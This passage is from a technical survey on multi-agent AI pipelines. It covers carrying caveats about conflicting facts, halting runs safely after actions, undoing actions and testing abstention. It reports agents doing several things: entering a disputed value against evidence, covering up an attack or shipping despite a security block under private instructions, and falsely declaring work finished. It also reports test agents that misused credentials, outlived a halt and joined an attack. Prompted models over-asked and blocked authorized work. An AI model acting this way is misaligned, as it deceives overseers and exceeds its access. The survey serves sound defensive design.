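Agents probably pass on an explicit caveat more often than the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study passed on numbers, which they had no particular reason to include. A developer can measure how often caveats are passed on and raise that rate by using a format that keeps later agents from easily dropping them, as the next section describes. As the rate rises, this reason for stopping sooner becomes weaker.

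The case against stopping sooner is that separate workers are expected to disagree. They read different files and may use different definitions, and a system with more workers makes more comparisons, each of which can raise a false alarm. Kim and colleagues found that contradictory content made up a median of 2.3% of the agents' reasoning in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. The percentages are rough because they come from an automatic measure of text similarity, but they suggest that disagreement is a warning sign and that successful runs also contain some of it. A pipeline that halted at every disagreement would therefore stop many runs that would have succeeded.

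Disagreement can also help a system find the right answer. *PARSER* (2026) describes a lead agent that sends questions to subagents, each of which reads part of a long document. In one case, the subagents returned different names for the people the question asked about. The lead kept two candidates and asked more specific questions about both. In another case, it accepted a short, direct answer even though another subagent had returned evidence against it. The lead should have followed up there too, but nothing in the system required it to.

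A coordinated system often has a better option than halting immediately, because the two workers haven't yet seen each other's evidence. The lead can ask each worker for the page, date and definition behind its figure. Suppose the flagged output has a 67% chance of being wrong, so stopping at once, with a loss of 20, is better than adding a caveat. If a follow-up adds a loss of 3 and settles half of the conflicts correctly, the expected loss falls to 13, even if the system stops whenever the follow-up fails. A single agent that has already compared both files has less to gain from checking again.

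A coordinated system has more reason than a single agent to hold back the steps that depend on a disputed figure, because later workers may treat the figure as settled. It should end the whole run sooner than a single agent would only if a follow-up is unlikely to help and the caveat is unlikely to reach the reader. For an irreversible payment, a caveat is no use, so both should stop at the same threshold if the chance of error is the same.

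## Carrying an unresolved conflict through to the final output

If a pipeline continues after a contradiction, the caveat has to accompany every result that depends on the disputed figure. In the revenue report, a note beside "$48 million" isn't enough, because the 10.4% profit margin and the sentence describing margins as "under pressure" depend on the same figure. A reader who turns straight to the conclusion won't see the caveat unless it appears there too.

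Zhang and colleagues found that workers often leave one of two conflicting claims out of their reports to the lead. A conflict that an agent has already noticed can also disappear later, when an agent fills in a form, shortens a message or softens a warning.

### Detection without consequence

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a study led by Salesforce, examined more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had private documents and tools and could communicate with the others only by message. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 modes. In one, "detection without consequence", an agent notices a contradiction and then acts as if it hadn't.

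In one security scenario, an analyst agent had evidence of an attack running on the machine vpn-gw-2, but the lead agent had isolated vpn-gw-1. The analyst pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2. The lead refused and told the analyst to preserve the conflict in its own record. The analyst did so only in its written account, which named vpn-gw-2 and noted that containment was unconfirmed. It still entered vpn-gw-1 in the contained-host field, which the scoring used.

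That entry is arguably an accurate record of what the lead did. But a program that reads only the field would treat the compromised machine as dealt with.

In another scenario, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for stock didn't match a public shipping board. It asked how many units were in the warehouse, but the merchant's agent wouldn't say. The shopping agent then gave up on the order, although the merchant had 40 units and the customer needed eight.

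These agents work for different people or organizations, whose interests may conflict. The lead in the security case had private instructions to cover up what happened, and the merchant's agent was concealing something too. A pipeline with one owner shouldn't contain agents like that, so the results may not transfer to it. The study also doesn't estimate how often each failure occurs. The analyst is the more relevant example for an ordinary pipeline, since it apparently had no part in the cover-up and still put the disputed value in the field after its lead overruled it.

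The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. Agents ran checks when the procedure required them. For example, in one software release, the first version of a model failed a required comparison, and the agents could release the model only after a later version matched exactly.

### Qualifications lost at handoffs

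In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured what a model drops when it summarizes a conversation for the next agent. They wrote 36 short scenarios that mixed facts the next agent needed with qualifications on those facts. Most qualifications limited who could learn something, but some were hedges such as "probably" or "not confirmed". Another model scored how well each fact and qualification survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved).

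| Summarizing model | Facts, 25-word limit | Qualifications, ordinary handoffs | Qualifications, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.690 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.557 |

The original conversations averaged only 29 words, so the models had little to cut. They kept nearly all the facts and dropped the qualifications. Hedges, the closest thing in the study to a caveat about revenue, scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek under the 25-word limit, though the scenarios contained only 14 hedges. In a separate test with three handoffs, where each agent recalled only part of the previous message, the scores for qualifications fell by 0.38 and 0.28 between the first and third handoffs.

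The wording of a qualification also affected whether the next agent heeded it. When GPT-5-mini received a private fact with no warning, it disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs. Adding "use discretion" lowered that to 35, "please consider not disclosing" to 6, and a plain statement that the fact was confidential to 2. This experiment was about privacy, so it applies to factual conflicts only by analogy, but it suggests that "treat revenue with caution" will have less effect on a writing agent than "do not calculate a margin from only one of these figures".

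*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings that should have stopped an action. In its tasks, a reviewer correctly found that a required approval was missing. The handoff often still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality, and the next agent went ahead. The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of which had played down the approval in this way, inserted up to four pieces of information and ran each one twice.

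| Inserted into the handoff | Next agent recognized the block | Next agent took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Stop status, missing approval, who can give it, safe alternative | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the missing approval | 90.6% | 0% |
| All but who can give it | 92.2% | 0% |
| All but the safe alternative | 91.4% | 0% |

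An explicit stop status had the largest effect. In a related test, adding only that status cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while naming the missing approval without the status left the rate at 73.4%. This result is partly built into the experiment, because the next agent was instructed to obey explicit blocks and treat caveats as non-blocking.

Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs unchanged and told the next agent to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%. This check protects one action, but any later agent that uses the same handoff still receives the weakened warning.

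### The conflict record

A developer can store the conflict as a separate record that the program passes along with the work, so the warning doesn't depend on each agent repeating it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying companies' agents, takes a similar approach to handoffs in general. It puts verified facts and unverified hypotheses in separate fields, and later agents must not relabel a hypothesis as a fact without independent evidence. It also gives every change to stored data a single named owner.

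A conflict record needs both claims, their sources, who found the conflict, what depends on it, its status and who may close it. It is also useful to include what would settle the conflict and what agents may do in the meantime. Suppose that the $41 million came from an investor fact sheet and the $48 million from a board presentation:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim A | Revenue was $41 million (fact sheet, page 2, year to December 2025) |
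| Claim B | Revenue was $48 million (board presentation, page 6, period not stated) |
| Found by | Comparison of the two workers' results, before drafting |
| Depends on it | Profit margin, comments on profitability, email to the bank |
| Does not depend on it | Profit of $5 million, sections on competitors and management |
| Status | Open: do not use either figure alone |
| Would settle it | Audited accounts, or the period the presentation covers |
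| May close it | The analyst |
| Until then | Give both figures and both margins, and hold the email |

The program gives the record a number and attaches that number to both revenue figures as a mark. Anything an agent calculates or writes from a marked figure gets the same mark, so the mark passes from revenue to the margin, and from the margin to the comment on profitability. Agents can't remove marks. Before releasing the report, the program checks that each marked passage has a caveat. When the analyst closes the record, the program reruns the steps that used the wrong figure and removes the marks.

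It is hard to work out which sentences depend on the conflict. If the writer receives all the findings at once, the program can't identify which ones the writer used for a given paragraph, and marking every paragraph as affected would be useless. The writer can insert a labelled placeholder wherever it needs a figure, and the program can then fill it in. A comment such as "under pressure" contains no figure, so the writer also has to list the findings behind each paragraph. A model can check that list for omissions, though it will miss some.

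Information in structured fields can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues gave agents a list of who was allowed to see each fact. With a correct list, two of the three models disclosed no private facts in 48 outputs, and the third disclosed some in four. With the permissions reversed, disclosures rose to between 35 and 44, about as many as with no warning. Asking models to summarize in a structured format didn't reliably help either, since two of the three preserved qualifications less well than in free text. The check that finds the conflict should therefore create the record, and later agents should receive it unchanged instead of writing their own version.

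The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to name who may close a conflict. In the table of inserted information, leaving out the responsible person made no difference to the next agent's action. But when handoffs passed an unresolved approval to an unnamed later agent, that agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases, the highest rate among the main conditions Sun and colleagues tested.

A name also has little effect if nothing enforces it. In one of the Salesforce-led study's scenarios, a security agent filed a decision to block a software release because it couldn't rule out a malicious component. The release agent, which had private instructions to ship, approved the release anyway. So the program itself has to block the dependent steps, as the previous section explained.

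### Writing the caveat from the record

A useless caveat for the revenue report might read:

> Some figures in this report come from sources that differ slightly. Please treat them with appropriate caution.

Like a general notice about AI errors, this doesn't identify the figures in doubt. "Slightly" is also wrong, as $48 million is 17% more than $41 million. A useful caveat takes its content from the record:

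> Revenue is unconfirmed. The investor fact sheet gives $41 million for the year to December 2025 (page 2). The board presentation gives $48 million but does not state the period (page 6). The profit margin is 12.2% on the first figure and 10.4% on the second. The audited accounts would settle the question.

The full explanation of the conflict belongs next to the revenue figure. Where the margin appears later, a few words are enough, such as "12.2% or 10.4%, depending on which revenue figure is right". If the summary mentions profitability, it needs this short version too.

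Writing "revenue of $41–48 million" would be misleading, because neither source supports a figure in between, and if both are wrong, the true figure could be outside the range.

### LatticeMind, StateFuse and full traces

The program also needs somewhere to keep the two claims while the agents work. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory in which every item has evidence, a time and a status: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Code checks for mechanical conflicts, such as two plans that need the same resource, and a model judges the conflicts that code can't settle. When two factual claims conflict, the system confirms the one with better evidence and keeps the other, marked as contested or superseded.

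The main test used 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark in which sources disagree and one answer is correct. The researchers replaced the sources' names with neutral labels so that a name like "authoritative source" couldn't reveal the answer. LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent that read all the evidence and 61% for a majority vote. In a test of memory for software projects, LatticeMind scored 0.83 and the best summary scored 0.70, mostly because LatticeMind kept track of where facts came from and when they changed. But on the histories of real projects, a one-pass summary did better, scoring 0.61 to LatticeMind's 0.51.

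ConflictBank scores systems on picking the right claim, so it doesn't show whether LatticeMind would leave a conflict open when the evidence can't settle it. For question answering, the next agent sees only the findings that remain after reconciliation. If LatticeMind chose the $48 million figure, the writer might never see the other one, even though it was still in memory. The system is better suited to conflicts in which one source clearly outranks the other.

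*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) keeps the choice out of the stored memory. Agents can add or retract claims but can't overwrite them. If a quantity should have one value and the active claims give two, the software creates a conflict object listing both. A program that reads the memory may choose one or abstain, without changing the stored claims for the next reader. An agent can also retract a claim by its content, which suppresses later copies. If the analyst rejects the $48 million figure, another worker that finds the same presentation can't accidentally restore it.

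Volkov and colleagues tested StateFuse on 282 questions with conflicting facts. When required to answer, all the systems were 97.5% accurate, including one that simply overwrote old values, because the latest fact was usually right. StateFuse also showed the conflict every time, which the overwriting system never did. A more cautious version of StateFuse, which abstained when the claims were too close to call, answered only 64.9% of questions correctly. It gave about 92 fewer right answers and only one fewer wrong answer. When a simple rule such as "take the latest" works that well, the pipeline should use it and keep the older claim on file.

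Cautious systems did better in a synthetic test of 50 tasks in which agents could verify facts before acting. Those that kept both claims succeeded in every task, while the overwriting system succeeded in 60% and acted confidently on a wrong value in the rest. But a plain list of all values did just as well as StateFuse in both tests. The benefit came from keeping both claims and allowing the system to abstain, so a developer can start with a list.

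The third option is to give every agent the full trace of the others' work, as Yan recommended for coding agents, so that no summary can drop a claim. This worked well in Heng's vocabulary-matching test, but that was a small task with explicit rules. Other evidence suggests that sharing more does not always help. In *TeamGym* (2026), a test of group decisions by agents with different information, success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the limit on each message increased from 32 to 128 tokens, but doubling the limit again brought no further gain.

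Agents can also ignore a qualification they have been given. Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the whole original conversation, including the explicit limits on disclosure. GPT-5-mini still disclosed the private fact in 20 of 48 outputs, compared with two when it received a prepared handoff with an explicit limit. The conversations were a few dozen words long, so the limits can't have been hard to find. Full traces are useful for investigating a conflict, but they don't replace a short record of what the next agent may do.

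### When a caveat is not enough

If the next stage is a program that reads only the revenue field, the pipeline has to reflect the caveat in that field. It can leave the field empty and set a separate status field to "disputed". The receiving program must reject the empty value, because some software would read it as zero. If nobody can change the receiving program, the pipeline should withhold the output. The security case shows the danger of putting one value in the field and the objection in the text.

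A caveat is also the wrong response when the conclusion depends on how the conflict is resolved. If the bank requires a margin of 11%, as in the earlier example, the company qualifies on only one of the revenue figures. The evidence doesn't support the statement "the company qualifies," even with a caveat. The pipeline can still finish the rest of the report, but it should describe the company's eligibility as undetermined and explain what would settle it.

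Finally, readers may stop paying attention if caveats are too common. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) provides some related evidence from three studies of people reviewing agents' work. Participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they had to read long lists of an agent's actions. Shorter summaries could hide errors. The researchers conclude that people need the detail and a way to navigate it. For a caveat, that means a short statement beside the result with a link to the full record. These studies didn't test caveats, so they can't show how many a reader will tolerate.

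A caveat helps only if it reaches the reader and the reader acts on it. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of error, adding a caveat was better than stopping only if it reached the reader more than 62.5% of the time. If 72% of caveats reach the reader and readers act on 80% of those, only 58% have any effect, so stopping is better. A developer can estimate how often readers act on caveats by recording how often analysts open the conflicting sources or change a decision after seeing one.

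The pipeline can use fewer caveats by leaving them off results that the conflict doesn't change. If several doubtful results come from a single conflict, the report can explain that conflict once and use a short caveat elsewhere, so that the analyst has one question to resolve instead of several.

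## Stopping a run safely when actions have been taken

A pipeline that has only written text can halt by making no more calls. If it has also paid for something, sent messages or changed files, halting is a procedure. Some actions are complete, others may be in progress, parallel workers may still be running, and one of them may hold a lock on a shared file. The steps are:

1. Block new irreversible actions.
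2. Stop the parallel workers or drain them (let each one finish the action it has begun, but not start another).
3. Record which actions are complete, which never started and which have an unknown outcome.
4. Undo what can be undone, where that leaves the user better off.
5. Release the locks.
6. Report what the system did, what it didn't do and what is still unknown.

Blocking comes first because workers take time to stop, and one could send a payment in the meantime. The record has to come after they have stopped, or it will immediately be out of date. The locks stay in place during the undoing so that no other agent can change a file while the program is restoring it.

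### Moving a flight from Thursday to Friday

Suppose a traveller asks a pipeline to move a flight by a day. A flight worker books the new seat and then cancels the old one. A hotel worker moves the hotel stay, and a third worker updates a shared itinerary and emails the traveller's host. The flight worker reports that the new seat is confirmed, but a check finds that the airline lists it as pending.

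The pipeline must not cancel the Thursday seat until the airline confirms the Friday one. Cancelling first can leave the traveller with no seat, which is worse than the two seats and cancellation fee that can result from booking first. Even if the agent issues the two requests in the right order, the surrounding program may carry them out in the wrong order, a fault that *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes. The program should therefore send the cancellation only after it has read the Friday confirmation in the airline's own record.

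When the check raises its flag, the program blocks the cancellation tool. It lets the hotel worker finish, because killing that worker in the middle of a booking would create a second unknown outcome. It then has this record:

| Action | State | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Friday seat | Requested, pending at the airline | Ask for its status, and don't book again |
| Cancel the Thursday seat | Not started | Keep it blocked |
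| Move the hotel stay | Complete, free to change until Wednesday | Leave it until the airline answers |
| Email the host | Complete | Send a correction if the seat falls through |
| Update the itinerary | Half finished, file locked | Restore the saved version, then release the lock |

Undoing everything immediately would be a mistake, because the traveller will still need the Friday hotel room if the airline confirms the seat an hour later.

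The pending seat is the most dangerous entry because the obvious response is to try again, which can duplicate the action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which a service carried out an action but its confirmation never arrived. The agents, which ran on two small Llama models now several generations old, completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

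An idempotency key can prevent this. It is an identifier that the program attaches to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks whose services supported these keys, the agents always recovered and never produced a duplicate. The other nine services didn't support them, so 45.4% of all trials still ended with a duplicate. If the airline doesn't support idempotency keys, the program has to look up the first request before it sends another.

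The report to the traveller might read:

> We have kept your Thursday flight because the airline lists your Friday seat as pending. We moved your hotel stay to Friday, and you can change it back free of charge until Wednesday. We also told your host to expect you on Friday. Please do not book another seat while this request is pending.

### Which workers to stop

Stopping only the agent that made the error may not be enough, because other agents may already have read its output, but stopping everything discards sound work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records which agents read which outputs. After an alert, the system uses this record to find the tasks affected by the faulty output. It then either pauses all of those tasks or blocks selected actions so that the error can't reach the outside world.

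One experiment compared Airlock with the controls in A2A (Google's protocol for communication between agents) and LangGraph (a toolkit for building agents). The test workflows had seven agents and a planted error.

| Way of stopping | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Median share of sound work kept without redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
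| LangGraph, roll back and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph's rollback restores an earlier state and runs every later step again. In these tests it repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which in the booking could mean reserving a second seat. Clearing the queue of pending actions wouldn't have been enough either, because the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alert arrived. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't started.

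In these tests, Airlock was given the exact output that was wrong, but a contradiction flag usually doesn't identify it. In 36 further runs, Airlock started from an alert that identified only a symptom, and it prevented all further harm in 27 of them. The other nine were exactly the runs in which the error came from the lead's original plan and had also reached other branches. If two workers' outputs conflict, the pipeline should therefore hold every action that depends on either output.

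Airlock also failed when Zhan and colleagues tried it with 63 agents. Its record of which agents had read what fell roughly 30 to 90 seconds behind, and harmful actions followed the alert in 21 of 22 runs. But it marked those runs as unresolved instead of reporting the error as contained.

Stopping agents doesn't remove the access they used. The Airlock paper describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which test agents used credentials for a shared software repository to set up a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A halt should therefore also withdraw any permission that the agents have misused.

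The program must also not treat a cancelled task as a finished one. In the system described in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), cancelling a subtask replaces its result with a marker, and the subtasks that depend on it go ahead. Under that rule, stopping the worker that books the Friday seat could allow the worker that cancels the Thursday seat to start.

Draining needs a time limit, and the lead agent is a poor choice to enforce it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found lead agents that didn't monitor their workers, and others that neither retried nor took over failed work. One lead assumed that a worker could run for two hours when the whole task was limited to 40 minutes.

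### Recording and undoing actions

The program should log each action before sending it and again when it ends. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that passes a cancellation on to tools and background agents, and records whether each action was completed, failed or cancelled. The runtime also tells the model not to attempt a denied action by other means.

A record of a request doesn't show that the requested action happened. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 398 pairs of runs in which one run had met a requirement and the other had violated it. They removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether an agent had received a message or whether a repair was still in force at the deadline. In 328 pairs, the two runs' remaining records were identical. In one of these pairs, both runs had restored a security setting, but a rollback had later reversed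 one of the repairs. For the booking, the log needs the airline's status for each seat and the time the program read it.

The usual method for undoing changes to the outside world is the saga, which comes from database research in 1987. It splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

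Someone has to prepare the actions that reverse a step in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that developers can't rely on a model to work out how to reverse a failed operation. Sometimes the information needed for a reversal no longer exists. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a deleted database, which nobody can restore without a copy. Each of its tools therefore has one part that saves what the reversal will need, one that performs the action and one that reverses it. The tools for payments and external emails have no reversing part, so the system holds those actions until every agent ahead in the order has finalized its changes.

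Compensation can also do damage. If the hotel worker has added a new address to the itinerary, restoring the earlier version erases that address. In tests with files, databases and browsers, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found that recovery depends on what the system saved and what changed afterwards. They also rated how reversible the actions of 536 tools are. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their rating differed from what the tool's own description implied. Their ratings are a draft, but the disagreement is a good reason to test an undo before relying on it.

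Such ratings can also help decide which actions need approval. On recorded runs, the researchers' guard paused the harmful action for approval in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18 of them. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Few systems have a comparable mechanism for recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

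### Releasing locks and finishing the cleanup

Even the strongest models in *CLASHarness* often failed to release locks. Across all 15 models, the failure rate was 58–72% for closing actions and 83–97% for timing checks, such as whether the model acted before a permission expired.

Agents passed 28.1% of attempts when a task only required investigating a conflict, 11.0% when they also had to resolve it by changing the state of the system, and 4.4% when the task required the full closing protocol. In a control group that didn't have to resolve the conflict, pass rates at the same points in the sequence were about equal (20.4% and 19.3%). Having to resolve the conflict lowered the pass rate by an estimated 18 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 29), though an exact test gave a borderline *p*-value of 0.052.

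Raising the step limit probably wouldn't fix this for the best model, GPT-6 Astra. It reached the limit in only 1.0% of tasks and often ended the run itself without cleaning up.

It is safer for the program to release the locks. Each lock can name its owner and have an expiry time. Once the owner has stopped and the undoing is complete, the program releases every lock the run still holds. If the program itself crashes, the locks are released when they expire. The expiry time has to be longer than the longest expected action, or a second agent could open the itinerary while the first is still writing to it.

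### The checkpoint in *Designing for Doubt*

A pipeline can avoid much of this cleanup by testing each action before it happens. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a checkpoint that runs before every tool call and looks for three kinds of gap:

| Gap | What is missing | Response | Example from the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A required input | Ask for that input by name | The traveller has two Thursday flights and didn't say which to move |
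| Verification | Confirmation of the current state | Make a limited check, then hand over to a person if it fails | The airline hasn't confirmed the new seat |
| Authority | Approval of this exact action | State the action and its effects, then ask for approval | The traveller agreed to the change but not to a $180 fare difference |

A contradiction usually creates a verification gap, because the system can't determine which version of the facts is current. The checkpoint always blocks the next call without ending the task. It also records the blocked tool, the missing condition and what happened next, so a developer can distinguish a deliberate pause from a crash.

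In the tested version, code first checks that the required fields are present, then tries to confirm the current state, with up to five retries half a second apart. An airline may need minutes to confirm a seat, so a booking pipeline would have to wait longer or pause. Finally, a separate GPT-4o model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved the action.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian evaluated this in 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and computer servers, all derived from 24 written by hand. In 120 scenarios, something was missing and the agent should have stopped, though the paper's counts for the three gaps add up to only 114. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything. They tested each model under three conditions: with no policy on stopping, with a policy in its prompt, and with the checkpoint.

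| Model | Hazardous actions blocked: no policy / prompt / checkpoint | Authorized actions completed: no policy / prompt / checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 83.3% / 90.0% | 79.2% / 4.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 77.5% / 90.0% | 70.8% / 79.2% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 63.3% / 87.5% | 91.7% / 83.3% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 75.8% / 90.8% | 25.0% / 4.2% / 75.0% |
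| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 75.8% / 90.0% | 29.2% / 8.3% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 81.7% / 90.8% | 45.8% / 62.5% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 77.5% / 88.3% | 54.2% / 66.7% / 83.3% |

The prompt made every model safer, but its effect on useful work was unpredictable. With the prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorized actions, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The checkpoint blocked more hazardous actions than the prompt did for all seven models. It also let all of them except Llama complete more authorized work.

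The checkpoint still failed to block 11 to 15 of the 120 hazardous actions, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to scenarios in which the agent refused without calling a tool, so the checkpoint never ran. If so, many of the apparent misses did no harm. The small size of the test is a bigger concern, because each of the 24 authorized scenarios accounts for more than four percentage points. The models are also now out of date.

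The paper also recommends showing the approval model only the user's message, to make it harder to manipulate. But the version in the test saw the whole conversation, so the results don't show how well the recommended design works. (The next section covers how often agents act first and abstain only afterwards.)

### CAVERT's gate on proposed writes

An action can have all its inputs and an approval that looks valid but still rely on old information. *Beyond Corrected Memory* describes an agent that places an order after receiving notice that its approval has been revoked. To catch this, the researchers built CAVERT, which includes a gate on writes (changes to stored data or an outside service).

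Language models first extract from the log who received which information and which actions relied on it, and code then applies fixed rules to the result. If a proposed write depends on information that has since been replaced, the gate blocks it and tells the agent what to reread before it makes a new proposal. In the booking, the flight worker might propose cancelling the Thursday seat because its notes list the Friday one as confirmed. The gate would require it to reread the airline's record first.

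Yu and colleagues tested CAVERT on 720 cases with planted faults, 180 in each of four environments, and compared it with a simpler set of rules that used the same gate. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, CAVERT succeeded in 122 cases, compared with 89 for the simpler rules. In LongCLI, which consists of long programming tasks, CAVERT made successful repairs that broke nothing else in 75 cases, compared with 51 for the simpler rules. CAVERT also did better in the other two environments.

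Blocking a write worked better than only telling the agent about the problem. With CAVERT's findings, which gave the agent better information about what to fix, the gate added 17.7 percentage points over a prompt, compared with 8.6 points with the simpler rules.

On 480 tasks without planted faults, agents scored an average of 0.7 points lower with CAVERT than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate set of long tasks, CAVERT used 24.6% more tokens and took five seconds longer per task.

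The full system also averaged 8.75 points higher than MemTX, which uses a different kind of gate. *MemTX* (2026) describes this gate as blocking irreversible calls while a relevant belief is still tentative. For example, an agent can't issue a refund until the system has settled whether the customer is eligible.

CAVERT's gate works only if it can intercept a write before the write takes effect, blocking the write has no side effects, and there is a source to reread. It can't recall the email to the host. If the source still contradicts another source after the agent rereads it, the pipeline has to pause or halt.

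### How agent frameworks stop a run

Agent toolkits provide ways to end or suspend a run, but developers have to add most of the procedure themselves.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, input guardrails in the company's toolkit start at the same time as the agent by default, so the agent may already have run tools when a guardrail stops the run. If the guardrail was checking whether a traveller may change a booking, for example, the agent could already have given up the old seat. A developer can prevent this by setting the guardrail to finish before the agent starts.

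Output guardrails run too late to stop earlier actions. A guardrail on a tool can check each call before it happens and either reject the call or halt the run. But OpenAI's toolkit applies tool guardrails only to functions the developer has defined, not to its built-in tools for running shell commands or operating a computer.

Resuming a run after a pause for approval can repeat actions already taken. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, warns that a resumed run restarts from the beginning of the step that paused. If one step books the Friday seat and then asks for permission to cancel the Thursday one, the run will book the Friday seat again when the traveller approves. The request for approval should come before any action in its step, or be in a separate step. LangChain also advises rechecking prices and availability after a long pause.

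A limit on the number of rounds can end the run between any two actions, such as booking one seat and cancelling the other. OpenAI's *Running agents* says that the toolkit normally raises an error when a run exceeds its limit, but a developer can supply a function that returns a prepared message instead. A traveller who is told only that the task was too long won't know that there are now two seats to pay for, so the developer's function is a good place to start the halt procedure.

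Some pipelines let the run reach its planned end but skip most of the remaining work. BioCypher's *Verification Pipeline* describes software for grading models' answers in up to 14 stages. After an error, later stages skip their work, except the last, which always runs and returns a result that includes whether an error occurred. This is a good pattern for the final report. In a pipeline that acts on the world, the stages that undo actions and release locks must also run after an error, because the error is what makes them necessary.

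Cancelling a run from outside is less certain than it sounds. Zhan and colleagues compared what several toolkits and protocols do with work that is already under way:

| Toolkit or protocol | What an operator can cancel | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | May continue, since cancellation isn't guaranteed |
| LangGraph | One run or several | A tool call may already have started |
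| AutoGen | A run | Some tools stop, others finish |
| CrewAI | Nothing directly, only time and iteration limits | No command to stop it |
| OpenAI's toolkit | A run that is streaming its output | Some tools stop, others continue |
| Model Context Protocol | A request or task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |

In AutoGen and OpenAI's toolkit, cancelling a run can interrupt tools that the developer wrote as asynchronous, which let the program do other work while they wait, but synchronous tools keep running. After cancelling, the program should therefore check with the airline whether the booking went through before it records the action as stopped.

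## Testing whether a system stops when it should

The usual measure of a pipeline, the share of tasks it completes, doesn't show whether it halts in the right runs. If a task should not be completed, a run that correctly halts scores the same as one that crashes, and a pipeline can raise its score by never halting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that judging agents only on completion biases them towards compliance. A test made up entirely of tasks that should be declined would instead give full marks to a pipeline that refused everything.

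### Two requests that differ by one number

The solution is to test the system on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that it should finish and one that it should not. In the earlier loan example, the company qualifies on either revenue figure if the bank requires a 10% margin, but on only one of them if the bank requires 11%. The pipeline should therefore answer the 10% version and decline to answer the 11% version, even though both have the same files and tools.

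Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the system handles both tasks correctly. A system that always finishes or always halts scores zero. One that halts at random with probability *h*, whatever the task, gets both tasks right with probability *h*(1 − *h*), which is at most 25%.

A pair is useful only if the tester is sure which task can be done. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, sensibly requires a demonstrated, permitted solution for each feasible task. Each blocked task needs a stated reason and a demonstrated way to stop without doing harm. A task doesn't count as infeasible just because an agent failed to find a solution, and an environment that is broken by accident counts as a defect in the test. For the 11% version of the loan task, the tester would have to make sure that no file contains audited accounts that settle the revenue.

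The test also has to distinguish declining a task from giving up on it. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, rather than abstaining.

### AgentAbstain's 263 pairs

*AgentAbstain*, which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released in July 2026, applies this design to agents that use tools. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as flight bookings, retail orders and file systems. The two tasks in a pair differ in one respect, which may be the request, the stored data or the tools. About half the pairs ask for an action and half for a report. Language models wrote the tasks and environments. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed.

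To score each run, code searches the action log for critical actions, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking. GPT-5.4 reads only the final message and judges whether the agent declined, asked a question or pointed out the problem. When the task asks for an action that the agent should not take, the agent passes only if it took no critical action and said that something was wrong. When the task asks for a report, the result depends only on the final message.

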